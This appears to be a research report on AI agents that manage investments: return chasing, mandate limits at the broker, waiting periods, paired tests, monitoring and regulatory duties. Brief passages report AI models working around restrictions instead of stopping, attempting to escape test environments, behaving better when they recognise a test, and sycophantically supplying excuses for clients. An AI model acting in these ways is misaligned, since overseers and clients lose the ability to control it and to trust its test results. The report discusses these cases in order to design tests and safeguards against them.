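Writing the mandate into the model's prompt is easier than changing the broker's system, but the model may follow it less closely over time. *FinPersona-Bench* (2026) tested 18 models in simulated trading. As market information accumulated, agents became more aggressive than their mandates allowed. In a crash scenario, the gap in behavior between agents with and without reminders of their mandate grew 4.4-fold by the end.

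*LiveOption* (2026) found less drift. Only one model, Llama-3.3-70B, strayed from its target position for long, and only under one of its mandates. But with Tesla shares, it was below target on 246 of 250 days.

Models can follow simple limits that they can see. In Cai and colleagues' main experiment, all 90 proposed portfolios respected the mandate's limits of 10% per company and 20 companies. In 24 of them, the largest holding was exactly 10%, which suggests that a model may treat a limit as a target. The fixed program still had to reduce holdings in 37 portfolios because the stocks were too thinly traded for positions of that size, a limit the models couldn't see directly.

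Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, show how much the rules around a model can matter. They took one set of forecasts for real prediction markets and applied different betting rules to it:

- Betting $10 on every forecast that looked profitable lost 10.7% of the money staked.
- Betting more on the forecasts that looked most profitable lost 55.5%, because the most confident mistakes received the most money.
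- Rejecting doubtful bets, capping the rest and sizing them cautiously gained 15.9%.

The last rule made only 42 bets, so the gain could be luck. But the forecasts were the same each time, so the differences came entirely from the rules.

A model may also work around a limit. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that when Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, they mostly worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a safeguard that resembles a broker's order check. Software that detects a model trying to escape a test environment blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. An order check is simpler because it only has to calculate whether a trade would break a limit.

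*Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that checks an agent can't bypass may slow trading too much. The delay matters to a firm that competes on speed, but a client who rebalances a few times a year wouldn't notice it.

Limits outside the model can't make its choices good. All six models that Zhang and colleagues tested lost money on Kalshi, the main exchange in the study, losing between 16% and 31% in 57 days. With a 15% cap on each bet, a model that lost four maximum bets in a row would have 52% of its money left. For most clients, target weights and a short list of permitted products would do more good than a cap on each bet.

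### Waiting periods, warnings and the display of returns

A client excited by a rally can ask to change the mandate itself. *Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, 2019) mathematically models how often a robo-adviser should ask clients about their risk tolerance. In the model, clients' actual tolerance changes, for example with age or income, but they also overstate it after good returns and understate it after bad ones.

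If an adviser questions a client frequently, the answers are up to date but distorted by recent returns. Asking less often reduces this bias because good and bad months average out, but the adviser may miss a real change. The best frequency is therefore lower for clients who react strongly to the market and higher for those whose circumstances change quickly.

This supports a waiting period in theory, but Capponi and colleagues didn't test one on clients. They cite a similar rule at Wealthfront, a US robo-adviser, which at the time let clients change their risk score only once a month. Wealthfront also encouraged anyone who attempted more than three changes in a year to try another investment manager.

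A 30-day wait gives impulses time to pass, but many rallies last much longer. A client who wants 80% in stocks after ten months of gains may want it even more a month later.

The evidence on how firms display returns is more direct. Maya Shaton's *The Display of Information and Household Investment Behavior* (2017) studies an Israeli rule that stopped retirement funds from displaying returns for periods shorter than 12 months. Savers could still find the monthly figures, but their money followed the latest month's return less closely, and trading fell by about 30%. An agent could likewise report 12-month returns unless the client asks for a shorter period.

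Showing returns less often can also make people willing to take more risk. In *The Effect of Myopia and Loss Aversion on Risk Taking* (1997), Richard Thaler, Amos Tversky and colleagues had students divide money between a simulated stock fund and a bond fund. Students who saw monthly results ended up with about 40% in stocks, while those who saw yearly results had about 70%. This could help a long-term investor who is too nervous to own stocks, but a client who already takes too much risk might take even more. A fixed target weight for stocks would limit that effect.

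Warnings need to be specific. *Worthless Warnings?* (Mercer, Palmiter and Taha, 2010) found that the standard warning in US fund advertisements didn't make people less willing to invest in a fund or lower the returns they expected from it. A stronger warning, that high returns generally don't persist, worked better. GPT-4o's forecasts also improved most when the prompt described the specific mistake. An agent should therefore tell the client that last year's best funds have rarely stayed on top, instead of repeating that past performance is no guarantee.

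### The client who insists

The client with $118,000 may hear all this and still want to put everything into a technology fund that gained 40% last year. The agent could refuse, delay, offer a small separate account, or comply and keep a record.

An agent that refuses a request protects the money in this account, but the client can disconnect it and buy the fund elsewhere. Capponi and colleagues expect some clients to be less forgiving of an algorithm than of a human adviser if it goes against their wishes and the market then moves against that decision. If the agent refused a client's request to hold 80% in stocks and stocks then rose 20%, the client would have $4,720 less than if the agent had obeyed.

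A delay is easier to justify, since the client can still get what they want by asking again after 30 days. The delay also gives the agent time to explain the risk and the client time to discuss the decision with someone else.

A separate account lets the client act on the idea at once with a small part of their money. If they put 5% of their savings, or $5,900, into the technology fund and it halves, they lose $2,950, or 2.5% of their savings. The limit has to apply to their total deposits, or they could add more after every gain or refill the account after every loss. It's unclear whether such an account would satisfy clients or encourage them to chase returns with the rest of their money.

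If the agent complies, it should record the request, the client's reason and the warning it gave. This record mostly protects the firm. It would help the client more if it included a prediction, for example that the fund will beat a broad index fund over the next year. After several requests like this, the agent could show the client how the earlier predictions turned out.

The agent should probably offer the separate account immediately and apply the waiting period to the rest. If the client still wants the change after the wait, the agent should usually make it and keep a record. Refusing makes sense when a loss would threaten money the client will soon need, as with the cautious 60-year-old who wants to put all their retirement savings into one sector.

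This approach leaves the final decision to the client in most cases. It's their money, and they may have good reasons for wanting more risk than they did last year. But the client also chose the mandate, usually at a calmer time. By waiting before it acts on the new request, the agent gives weight to both decisions, which it wouldn't do if it refused permanently or complied immediately.

A mandate with target weights keeps the share of stocks fixed, even when a frightened client wants to sell in a recession. Capponi and colleagues suggest fixed weights as a reasonable middle ground between selling stocks in a recession and buying more. In their model, buying more improves the return for each unit of risk, because stocks then offer better rewards. However, selling does more harm than buying the same amount does good, and recessions are hard to recognize as they happen.

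### When limits block sound changes

Suppose stocks fall 20% and the client loses their job in the same month. They have $56,640 in stocks and want to sell half to reduce their risk until they find work. In the broker's system, this sale looks the same as panic selling. If the client has to wait 30 days and stocks fall another 10%, the delay costs them $2,832. If stocks rise 10% instead, the client gains the same amount. The wait may therefore cost little on average, but someone without a salary may not be able to afford the loss.

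Clients should never have to wait to withdraw money or to make changes that follow from events such as losing a job, retiring, getting ill or buying a home. The language model can ask whether the client would want the same change if prices had stayed flat. Some clients will invent a reason, and a sycophantic model might suggest one, so the client should have to confirm the event in the broker's own app, outside the conversation with the model.

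Limits also restrain an agent when it is right, a problem Zhang and colleagues acknowledge with their 15% cap. If a bet costs 60 cents and has a 90% chance of paying a dollar, the expected profit is 50%, and a model that correctly estimates those odds should be able to bet a large amount. In ordinary investing, the lost profit is probably small, because there is little evidence that language models can reliably identify such bargains.

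A mandate can also become outdated. A plan with 80% in stocks may suit someone at 35 but not at 60, and limits that enforce it too rigidly would keep the client in the wrong portfolio. The agent should review the plan with the client every year on a date set in advance, so that rallies and crashes don't determine when the review happens.

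## How can an agent be tested for return chasing?

A tester can change only a fund's past returns and see whether the agent buys more of the fund when those returns are higher. This paired test needs few resources and doesn't depend on what markets do next. The tester can then use simulated clients to see how the agent behaves over years, and monitor real accounts to check whether it behaves the same way there. Many benchmarks rank agents by their profits on past data, which are a very poor measure of return chasing.

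### The paired test

The agent gets the same client and the same fund twice, in separate sessions with no shared memory. In this illustration, the tester swaps the fund's latest yearly return with the one from nine years earlier, which leaves the ten-year return unchanged:

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Client's age, savings, goals and holdings | Same | Same |
| Fund's fee, holdings and ten-year return | Same | Same |
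| Return in the latest year | +30% | −5% |
| Return nine years earlier | −5% | +30% |
| Average weight the agent gives the fund | 24% | 15% |

The agent's loading on past returns is the change in weight divided by the change in the latest return:

(24 − 15) / (30 − (−5)) = 9 / 35 ≈ 0.26

Each extra point of return last year adds about 0.26 points to the fund's weight. An agent that followed fixed target weights would have a loading of zero.

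One pair proves little, because answers vary. Suppose the tester runs 200 pairs, each with a different client and fund, and the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of the average difference is 20 / √200, or about 1.4 points. The 95% interval for the average difference runs from 6.2 to 11.8 points, or from 0.18 to 0.34 points per point of past return. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large.

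Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, ran a test with this structure but changed a different fact. They asked seven models how much 800 real US households should hold in stocks. The two versions of each household differed only in the answer to a question about risk, which the same person had answered twice, two years apart. The recommended share of stocks moved by 10 to 16 points on average, compared with 0.6 to 4.2 points when they sent an identical prompt twice, so most of the movement came from the changed answer. A test for return chasing also needs to send identical prompts twice, to measure how much the advice varies when nothing has changed.

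For the same number of requests, testing more clients gives a more precise estimate than repeating each question. When researchers repeated an identical request, GPT-5.2's recommended share of stocks had a standard deviation of 6.5 points. Noise of that size would explain only about a fifth of the variance in the example, so asking every question twice would cut the standard error only from 1.4 points to 1.3. Using twice as many clients would take the same number of requests and cut it to 1.0.

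The tester should keep the sign of each difference when averaging, because random variation would make the average size of the differences positive even for an agent that ignored past returns. Bakshi and colleagues averaged the size of the changes regardless of direction, which suited their question.

A full test would also vary returns over the last week and month, include funds the client already owns, and present some histories as charts. Bini and colleagues showed models price charts for 1,000 stocks and asked how much they would invest. The amounts chosen by larger models depended more on the returns that stand out visually. An agent that passes with a table of numbers might therefore still fail with a chart.

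### Testing orders as well as forecasts

An agent may not trade on its forecasts, so asking the model for a forecast may not show whether it will chase returns with a client's money. AI traders acted closely on their forecasts in the simulated markets that Ouyang and Sui studied, but an agent whose orders come from target weights could make equally bad forecasts without harming the client.

An agent can also reason correctly about a risk and take it anyway. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two fleets of AI agents that traded cryptocurrency and similar products for users. Agents in the second fleet often traded with borrowed money, and the exchange would close a position if the price moved too far against it. In 45% of new trades, the agent stated how far the price was from that point. It still chose positions of the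 same size as in other trades, and 5.8% of these trades ended in a forced closure, compared with 1.2% of the rest.

The tester should connect the complete agent, with its usual instructions, tools and data, to a practice account and record its orders. If the broker's system checks orders against a mandate, the tester should record them both before and after the check. An agent that tries to buy nine percentage points more of a recent winner still has a tendency to chase returns, even if the broker blocks every order. The tester should also record what the agent tells the client, because the client might respond by changing the mandate.

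Tests of single decisions can be small. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) gave three models 108 market snapshots, three times each, and asked for one order per snapshot. Even when only prices changed, the models responded differently.

### Separating chasing from a momentum strategy

Some clients want a momentum strategy, and an agent that carries it out will buy recent winners. The tester can therefore run the same pairs under two mandates. One doesn't mention momentum, and the loading there should be close to zero. The other sets out a tested momentum rule, so the tester uses ordinary software to calculate what the rule would buy and measures how far the agent's orders differ from that.

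Suppose the rule ranks stocks by their returns from six months ago to one month ago, and can use up to 5% of the account. Changing last month's return shouldn't change the agent's trades, because the rule ignores that month. If the agent buys more when that return is higher, it is adding its own return chasing to the client's strategy. The test should also run past the rule's selling date, to catch an agent that buys by the rule but keeps its winners too long.

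A model may favor momentum without being asked to. *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) gives models two opposing arguments about a trade, a momentum argument that the price trend will continue and a contrarian argument that it will reverse. Each view supports buying in half the cases and selling in the other half. If a model sides with momentum much more than half the time, it prefers that view and isn't just inclined to buy.

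### Simulated clients

A paired test covers one decision, but a client may ask for last year's winner again after every rally. A tester can check how the agent handles repeated requests by having it manage simulated accounts over many possible market histories. *FORESIGHT-9* (2026) provides nine invented histories that start from real data in July 2026 and run through 2035, so no model can have memorized them. They are stress scenarios, and nine are too few to estimate the agent's average behavior, but a tester could generate hundreds more histories with a simple statistical model.

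The test should use pairs of market histories that are identical until the client makes a request. After that, the market rises in one and falls in the other. When the agent responds, it can't know which will happen, so the tester should judge its response by the same standard in both.

A test needs at least three clients. The first asks every January to move everything into last year's best fund. The second panics after stocks fall 20% and asks to sell all their stocks. The third makes the same request, but does so because they have lost their job. Without the third client, an agent could pass by refusing every change.

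Suppose the panicking client's mandate calls for 60% in stocks. A month after the request, they hold nothing in stocks if they manage the account alone and 35% if they use the agent. The agent has prevented more than half of the departure from the mandate, but the client is still 25 percentage points below the target.

The first test client should have a personal profile as well as a request. In *The Price of Agreement* (2026), financial agents' accuracy fell only slightly or moderately when a user disputed a correct answer, but much more when the user's profile conflicted with it. A client who made a fortune in technology funds and finds index funds timid may therefore be a harder test than one who repeats the same demand five times.

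An agent can avoid acting on a client's passing mood and still respond to real changes. In a scripted test, Bakshi and colleagues had models ask one clarifying question when a client's answer about risk changed. If the client then corrected the answer, the average change in recommended stocks fell from 33.5 points to 1.9. If the client confirmed the new answer, the models still adjusted their advice.

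Language models often play the simulated clients, but they don't always play them well. A simulated client that is supposed to panic is no use for testing an agent if it doesn't reliably panic. *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions* (2026) gave simulated investors five descriptions, from very willing to take risks to very cautious. In five of six combinations of simulator and investor type, a more cautious description sometimes produced larger orders.

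In *ShiJianBench*, Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fitted their simulated clients to records of 7,199 real users of Chinese funds. They used 80% of the users to adjust the simulation and the other 20% to check it. They then ran each client through the same market with and without an adviser, and took the difference as the adviser's effect. Simulated clients who resemble Chinese fund investors on average may still react differently from an American retiree.

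### Why profit is a poor test

Return chasing can be profitable for years while prices keep rising, so it may score well in a backtest, which simulates trading on past data. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* shows that an agent's return reveals little about its behavior. It analyzes 91 runs of six models trading 56 large US stocks in 2020, 2022 and 2026. The agents had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak in February 2020, 14% at the low in March, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

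A panicking client would have traded in much the same way. Yet in the runs that hid companies' names, every model made money on average over the year, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 25.4%, compared with 17.2% for an S&P 500 fund. The sales don't prove that the agents were reacting to past returns, because their instructions also included volatility and other warning signs. The profits don't settle the question either, but a paired test could show whether past returns caused the sales.

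Rising markets make almost any agent that holds stocks look skilled. To allow for this, the study splits each agent's daily return above cash into parts:

return = α + b₁ × market + b₂ × size + b₃ × growth + b₄ × momentum + error

The b terms measure how closely the account moved with the whole market, small companies, growth stocks and recent winners. Alpha (α) is the average return left over, which could reflect skill at picking stocks. None of the 91 alphas was statistically significant, and in the typical run, market and style exposure accounted for 78% of the return. A high b₄, the term for recent winners, is a reason to look for return chasing, but a declared momentum strategy would also raise it.

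In *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026), a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, bought before at least 589 of 598 company earnings announcements, so it earned about as much as always buying would have.

Short samples also make skill hard to detect. With about a year of daily returns, alpha typically had a standard error of 7.2 percentage points, so an agent would need to beat its benchmark by about 14 points to show skill. Detecting an edge of 2 points a year would take roughly 52 years of similar data. Two runs of the same model over the same period, with different random seeds, ended 5.2 points apart on average. In the OpenPM tests by Cai and colleagues, GPT-5 earned the most of five models when each chose a portfolio once, and the least when each traded daily over the same 44 days.

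Look-ahead bias can come from the test data or the model's memory. For example, one backtest matched headlines to prices by date, even though many of the headlines had appeared after the market closed. In that backtest, a simple rule that bought after good company news and sold short after bad news earned 0.32% per trade. When the rule could trade only after publication, it lost 0.07% per trade.

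OpenPM prevents this kind of leak by hiding each record until the time it became available. A tester can also replace all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones, then check that nothing the agent saw up to that day has changed. The chosen day must be one on which the agent made a decision. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* reports that checks on decision days caught all 48 planted leaks, while checks on fixed days missed most of those in the 2026 runs.

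Hiding later records from a model doesn't remove what it learned in training. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) measured this memory by giving a model only a company's name and a date and asking whether the share price rose or fell that day, with "don't know" as a third option. For example, Kodak's shares soared in July 2020, the day after it announced a government loan. Llama-3.3-70B put the probability of a rise that day at 0.9999 without seeing any news.

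Gao and colleagues add up the probabilities the model gives to "up" and "down" and use the total as a measure of recall. They then estimate:

outcome = a + b × forecast + c × recall + d × (forecast × recall)

A positive d means that forecasts work better where the model's answers indicate recall of what happened, which suggests that the forecasts rely partly on memory. When the model forecast stock returns from news, a one-standard-deviation increase in recall raised the forecasts' apparent predictive power by about a third. This effect disappeared for dates after the model's training data ended.

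It isn't always obvious where a model's knowledge ends. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) tested 15 models on economic data with the true date, a false date or no date. Some models became more pessimistic when a false date placed ordinary data in a crisis such as 2008. The models' recall of outcomes often stopped several months, and as many as eight, before the developer's published cutoff, but one model's recall continued a month past it. A tester should measure where a model's recall stops and leave a margin after that point.

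Memorized market data can greatly inflate a model's test results. In *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026), standard models' excess returns fell by more than 15 percentage points outside the period their training data covered. But memorization doesn't always improve forecasts: GPT-5.6 Luna had memorized many stocks' movements in 2022, yet its forecasts for that year were no better with the companies' names than without them.

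The paired test avoids most of these problems. It uses invented funds without dates, so the agent can't have memorized any later returns, and the score doesn't depend on later returns anyway.

### Monitoring after release

Real clients will ask for things that no tester thought of, so a broker should keep measuring what the agent does in their accounts. Four measures would cover most of the problem:

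| Measure | How to calculate it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Loading of purchases on past returns | Relate purchases beyond those the mandate requires to each fund's earlier return | Clients' own requests and declared momentum strategies |
| Turnover | Divide a year's purchases by the account's average value, leaving out deposits and rebalancing | One badly timed switch a year hardly shows |
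| Gap between time-weighted and money-weighted returns | Compare it with the gap for an imaginary account that has the same deposits but follows the mandate | Regular saving and the hindsight effect create gaps too |
| Similarity of trades | Count how many accounts make the same trade on the same day, and compare their holdings | Accounts with similar mandates rebalance together |

The loading on past returns would probably reveal a problem first, because it doesn't depend on what prices do next. Barton and colleagues used a similar measure. The share of positions that their second fleet's agents opened after a rise of more than 0.75% in an hour was 2.46 times the share of available choices with such a rise. On average, prices did not reliably rise further over the next four hours. The researchers say such ratios become readable within a day, while profits need weeks. Some users had chosen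 a momentum style, so not all of this was undeclared return chasing. Short-term crypto traders also aren't a good guide to retirement accounts.

An agent may have a high loading because of the data it receives. These agents received a list of movers that included the three biggest gainers. They chose the third-biggest gainer 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which just missed the list. Before replacing the model, a broker should check whether its own data feed puts recent winners at the top.

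A broker can measure how similar two accounts are by dividing the number of investments they share by the number of different investments they hold between them. In the first fleet, average similarity rose from 0.30 to 0.47 over three weeks. On one day, 1,544 of 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within an hour.

When a thousand accounts buy the same fund on the same day, their results aren't independent evidence. Barton and colleagues treat each market day as one observation, because counting every position separately made their margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow. They also compared groups of agents with identical instructions and found that their results differed by about $3,500. A broker comparing two agents needs a similar control to know how large a difference chance can produce.

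### Updates and agents that recognize a test

A passing result applies only to the version tested. Jia ran the same Qwen model at two levels of numerical precision, which companies vary to cut computing costs. The effect of showing the model a date was 19.3 percentage points at the lower precision and 5.6 at the higher. A firm should therefore repeat the paired test whenever it changes the model, its instructions, its tools or its data, and keep the old version available in case the new one fails.

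When a customer connects an outside agent, the broker may not know when the agent's model changes. The broker could connect the most popular outside agents to practice accounts and run 20 pairs a day on each, which would give it 200 pairs for each agent every ten days.

An agent might also recognize the test and behave better than usual. Pairing doesn't prevent this, since the agent could ignore past returns in both versions. The tester can make recognition harder by using ordinary wording, mixing test cases with unrelated requests, and inventing new funds each time. The tester can publish the method but should keep the exact cases private, because they could end up in future models' training data.

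Tests built from real requests would be harder for an agent to recognize. With clients' permission, a firm could remove identifying details from the requests, change only the past returns, and record the agent's orders without sending them to the market. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 recorded trading situations to compare models, though they didn't alter past returns. If an agent has a loading of 0.02 in tests and 0.20 in similar live accounts, the firm should act on the live figure unless clients' requests explain it.

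### Who should test, and what should count as a pass

The firm that offers the agent should run the full test, because it controls the instructions, the data and the order checks. The model's developer can test the model alone, but a broker may add a list of top performers that changes the result. Because the firm has an interest in passing, an independent tester should repeat a sample of the test with cases the firm has not seen. Bakshi and colleagues released their code so that firms and regulators could run the audit, whether or not the law requires it.

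Cost is not a major obstacle to testing. Jia's audits of two mid-priced models cost $19 and $29. The $29 audit processed 10.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. At that rate, testing 200 pairs of requests with 5,000 tokens per request would cost about $6. Testing an agent that searches the web and uses several tools would cost more, and simulating years of conversations would cost much more.

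Human advisers encouraged return chasing when researchers posed as clients, so their behavior would be a poor pass mark for an agent. Choukhmane and colleagues compare AI models' advice with what people do on their own and with the best plan in a mathematical model of a person's life. What people do on their own is a low standard, and the best plan depends on assumptions about future returns and how much risk a client should take.

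A rule-based portfolio is easier to defend as a standard, because the client could get one cheaply and it keeps to the mandate. It is also a demanding standard. In tests by Gong and colleagues, a fixed rule that used the client's profile scored 64.9 on investors' outcomes, slightly above the best language model's 64.1, although the leading models gave much better personalized explanations.

In the paired test, "no worse than a rule" would mean a loading of exactly zero, which no finite number of pairs can prove. Finding no significant difference is not enough either, because with only 20 pairs, an agent that gave recent winners nine extra points would go undetected about half the time.

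A firm should instead set a limit in advance and require the whole 95% interval to fall within it. Suppose the limit is a loading of 0.10 in either direction, or 3.5 points of weight in the example. If a fund's return last year had been 40 points higher, an agent within the limit would put at most about $4,000 more of a client's $100,000 in it on average. The client would lose $2,000 of that extra money if the fund halved. To pass, an agent's measured difference would have to be within about 0.7 points of zero with 200 pairs, or 2.1 points with 800. The limit should apply in both directions because an agent that always bets against recent winners also departs from the plan.

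The average difference can be small even when an agent makes serious mistakes for a few clients. If an agent ignored past returns for 95 clients in 100 but moved 40 points into last year's winner for the other five, the average difference would be only two points. The firm should therefore also limit the share of clients whose portfolios change by more than, say, ten points, after allowing for the changes that identical prompts produce.

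Strict limits could exclude an agent that chases returns slightly but stops nervous clients from selling everything in a crash. Testing the agent on the simulated clients would show whether it does stop them. If it does, the firm could let the agent talk to clients but have a rule place the orders, so clients would get the help without the return chasing.

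## Who answers for the agent, and what should regulators require?

An adviser or broker that offers its own agent is generally responsible for that agent's advice. When a customer connects an agent from an AI company, the broker can probably treat the agent's orders as the customer's own, and it is unclear whether the AI company owes the customer any duty. This gap in responsibility is the main reason to put limits on orders at the broker, because those limits work no matter who runs the agent or why it trades.

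Suppose the cautious 60-year-old with $400,000 tells an agent to make the money grow. The agent moves everything into last year's best technology fund, which then loses half its value. Who answers for the $200,000 loss depends on whose agent it was.

### An adviser's own agent

Responsibility is clearest when an investment adviser uses the agent. The adviser's fiduciary duty covers the advice and the account, so it applies whether a person or a program picked the fund. SEC staff applied the same reasoning to robo-advisers in 2017. The adviser might recover money from the model's developer under a contract, but it can't make the client pursue the developer instead.

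A breach may even be easier to prove with an agent than with a human adviser. If the adviser kept the version of the agent it used, a supervisor can run a paired test to find out whether last year's return drove the recommendation, whereas a conversation between two people can't be rerun. An adviser that had never run such a test would struggle to show that it had a reasonable basis for relying on the agent.

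It is less clear how closely a person has to supervise the agent. Brian Daly, the director of the SEC's investment management division, said in January that AI models able to carry out their own recommendations shouldn't replace human judgment, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026). Daly was talking about how advisers vote clients' shares, but if the same principle applies to trading, it probably wouldn't require a person to approve every rebalancing trade, since robo-advisers have rebalanced automatically for years. However, robo-advisers follow a formula, and a language model that chooses its own trades is much harder to predict.

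### A broker's own agent

A broker's duty of care depends on whether it made a recommendation. If its agent suggests a particular fund to a particular customer, the broker has almost certainly made one. If the agent can trade without the customer's approval, the broker may have discretion over the account. In 2019 the SEC said that unlimited discretion goes beyond what a firm can do as a broker alone, so a firm with that discretion would have to register as an adviser and accept an adviser's duties.

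The same agent can therefore fall under different duties depending on what the customer tells it:

| Instruction | Broker's own agent | Customer-connected agent |
|---|---|---|
| "Buy $5,000 of this fund" | Customer's own order | Customer's own order |
| "Every January, move everything into last year's best sector fund" | Probably the customer's own order, unless the agent suggested the rule | Customer's own order |
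| "Find me a technology fund," and the customer approves the choice | Recommendation by the broker | Possibly advice, but not from the broker |
| "Make this money grow," with no approval of trades | The broker probably owes an adviser's duties | Unclear who owes a duty, if anyone |

The January rule is plain return chasing, and Regulation Best Interest probably does nothing about it. It may be hard to tell whose idea the rule was. A customer might ask the agent what has done well lately, get the names of three funds, and tell it to buy the top one. FINRA is more likely to treat a communication as a recommendation if it is tailored to the customer, and an agent that can see someone's age and holdings tailors much of what it writes. A broker needs to keep the whole conversation, because the order alone won't show who suggested the fund.

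### An agent the customer connects

Here the broker has a fairly strong argument. The customer chose the program, gave it permission to trade and funded the account. If they had given their brother the same permission, the broker wouldn't owe a duty of care just for carrying out the brother's orders. Brokers call a trade "unsolicited" when they didn't recommend it, and under current US rules an order from a customer's agent probably counts as one.

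However, that label describes only what the broker did. The 60-year-old never thought of the technology fund, so this isn't an unprompted order in the ordinary sense.

The broker's argument is weaker if the broker does more than carry out orders. Regulation Best Interest also covers recommendations of investment strategies and types of account. A general announcement that customers can now connect agents is probably not a recommendation, but a message urging one customer to open an agentic account with their idle cash comes much closer to being one. A broker that ranked outside agents by profit would also be taking a risk, although no regulator seems to have ruled on such a case.

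The AI company's position is even less certain. US law broadly defines an investment adviser as someone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court excluded publishers of impersonal advice, but an agent that reads a customer's holdings and buys a fund for them is hardly impersonal. The company could argue that it sells a general-purpose program for a monthly fee and that the customer wrote the instruction, just as a spreadsheet maker isn't regulated as an adviser when a customer uses its software to pick stocks. This comparison weakens as the program makes more of the choices, and it would be very weak if the company advertised its agent as a stock picker.

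If neither company owes a duty of care, the customer bears the whole loss. The broker still has to seek good prices and watch for manipulation. Under the SEC's market access rule, it must also block orders that exceed preset credit limits or look like errors. None of these duties requires the broker to check whether the fund suits the customer.

UK customers have somewhat more protection, because the Consumer Duty applies to the broker even when it gives no advice. But the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) may not have authority over the AI company. Mills (2026) warns in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for the FCA, that general-purpose AI can shape people's financial decisions without clearly carrying out a regulated activity. About 26% of UK consumers trust tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, and few realize that the formal routes to compensation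 won't apply.

### What regulators have said

On June 23, 2026, Bill Foster, Brad Sherman and five other House Democrats sent SEC chairman Paul Atkins 13 questions about agentic trading. Their letter covers most of the gaps above (Office of Rep. Foster, 2026). The lawmakers asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent changes the broker's duties, when an agent's developer must register as a broker or adviser, and whether agents must act in the user's best interest. They also asked whether the SEC had approved any of the launches and whether Congress needs to change the law. They wanted answers by July 31, but the SEC doesn't appear to have published any.

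Atkins had already said in a May speech, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, that "firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy," though he added that the SEC would not dictate which models they use. He was speaking personally, not for the Commission. His statement fits an adviser's or broker's own agent well, but when a customer connects an agent, the broker can say that the customer deployed it.

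On November 9 the SEC held a roundtable on machine-readable data and "super intelligence," the Trump administration's name for AI. Alois (2026) reports in *SEC And AI* that the panels were to discuss how market participants use both, the risks and costs, and how the SEC could support them. Bulusu (2026) reports in *SEC chair calls for industry collaboration on high-quality data standards* that Atkins warned that the technology depends on the integrity of its inputs. Better data would prevent some bad trades, but it would not stop return chasing, because an agent can still use an accurate list of last year's best funds to buy the top one.

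FINRA has given brokers more practical guidance. Its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, was the first to discuss the risks of AI agents (Debevoise, *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report*, 2025). The law firm DLA Piper (2025) understood FINRA to expect some human oversight or quality control when firms use generative AI.

The 2027 report goes further. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) lists FINRA's suggestions, which are not rules. They include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems. A broker that applied the last suggestion literally to its customer products couldn't offer an agent that places orders directly. It could still let a language model talk with the customer while ordinary software calculates and places the orders.

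The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) concluded that the UK's regulatory framework is broadly sound but that the boundary of regulated activities needs attention. The Treasury sets that boundary, so the FCA can recommend moving it but can't do so alone. The review also proposed a trusted protocol that would tie each agent to an identified customer and to a limited mandate that the customer can revoke. Its seven recommendations are for the FCA Board to consider and are not yet policy.

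The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) said in May 2024 that MiFID II applies in full when investment firms use AI. A firm's management body remains responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. Firms also need controls on employees' use of public chatbots. The statement covers regulated firms, so it leaves the same gap for an AI company whose program a customer connects on their own.

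### Which measures would reach a mistaken belief?

Most of these statements are about who is responsible rather than what an agent should do differently. A model earns no commission, so a regulator has to ask whether a measure would work on an agent that chases returns only because it predicts that last year's winner will keep winning.

| Measure | Reaches chasing caused by belief? | Reaches customer-connected agents? |
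|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Slightly | Yes, if the broker or AI company must provide it |
| Conflict rules | No | Only where a regulated firm has an interest |
| Best-interest duty on agent providers | Partly | Yes, except agents that customers run themselves |
| Compulsory paired tests | Yes | The common ones |
| Default mandates and turnover caps | Yes, within the limits they set | Yes |
| Reports of money-weighted returns | Indirectly | Yes |
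| Limits on advertising recent performance | Partly, through customers' choice of agent | Yes, if the rule also covers AI companies |

No study has compared these measures on real agents, so the ratings are based on how each one would work and on evidence from related rules.

### Disclosure and conflicts of interest

Disclosure is cheap and leaves customers free to choose. But brokers already warn that agents can make mistakes, and people tend to ignore general warnings about past performance. A long disclaimer may mainly help the broker argue that the customer accepted the risk.

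A measure of how strongly past returns influence an agent's choices, taken from a paired test, would be more useful. Customers could compare agents on that measure, although someone who expects past winners to keep winning might see a high score as an advantage.

Conflict rules remove a firm's reason to give bad advice. In 2023 the SEC proposed requiring brokers and advisers to identify cases where their predictive technology put the firm's interest ahead of the investor's, and to eliminate or neutralize the effect. Critics objected that the definition was so broad it could cover an ordinary spreadsheet. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

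The House Democrats want the SEC to revisit the rule. A narrower version could cover only agents that recommend or place trades, which would answer the objection about spreadsheets. It might stop a broker that earns money on each order from tuning its agent to trade often. But a model that extrapolates from past returns would still comply if the firm didn't benefit from it.

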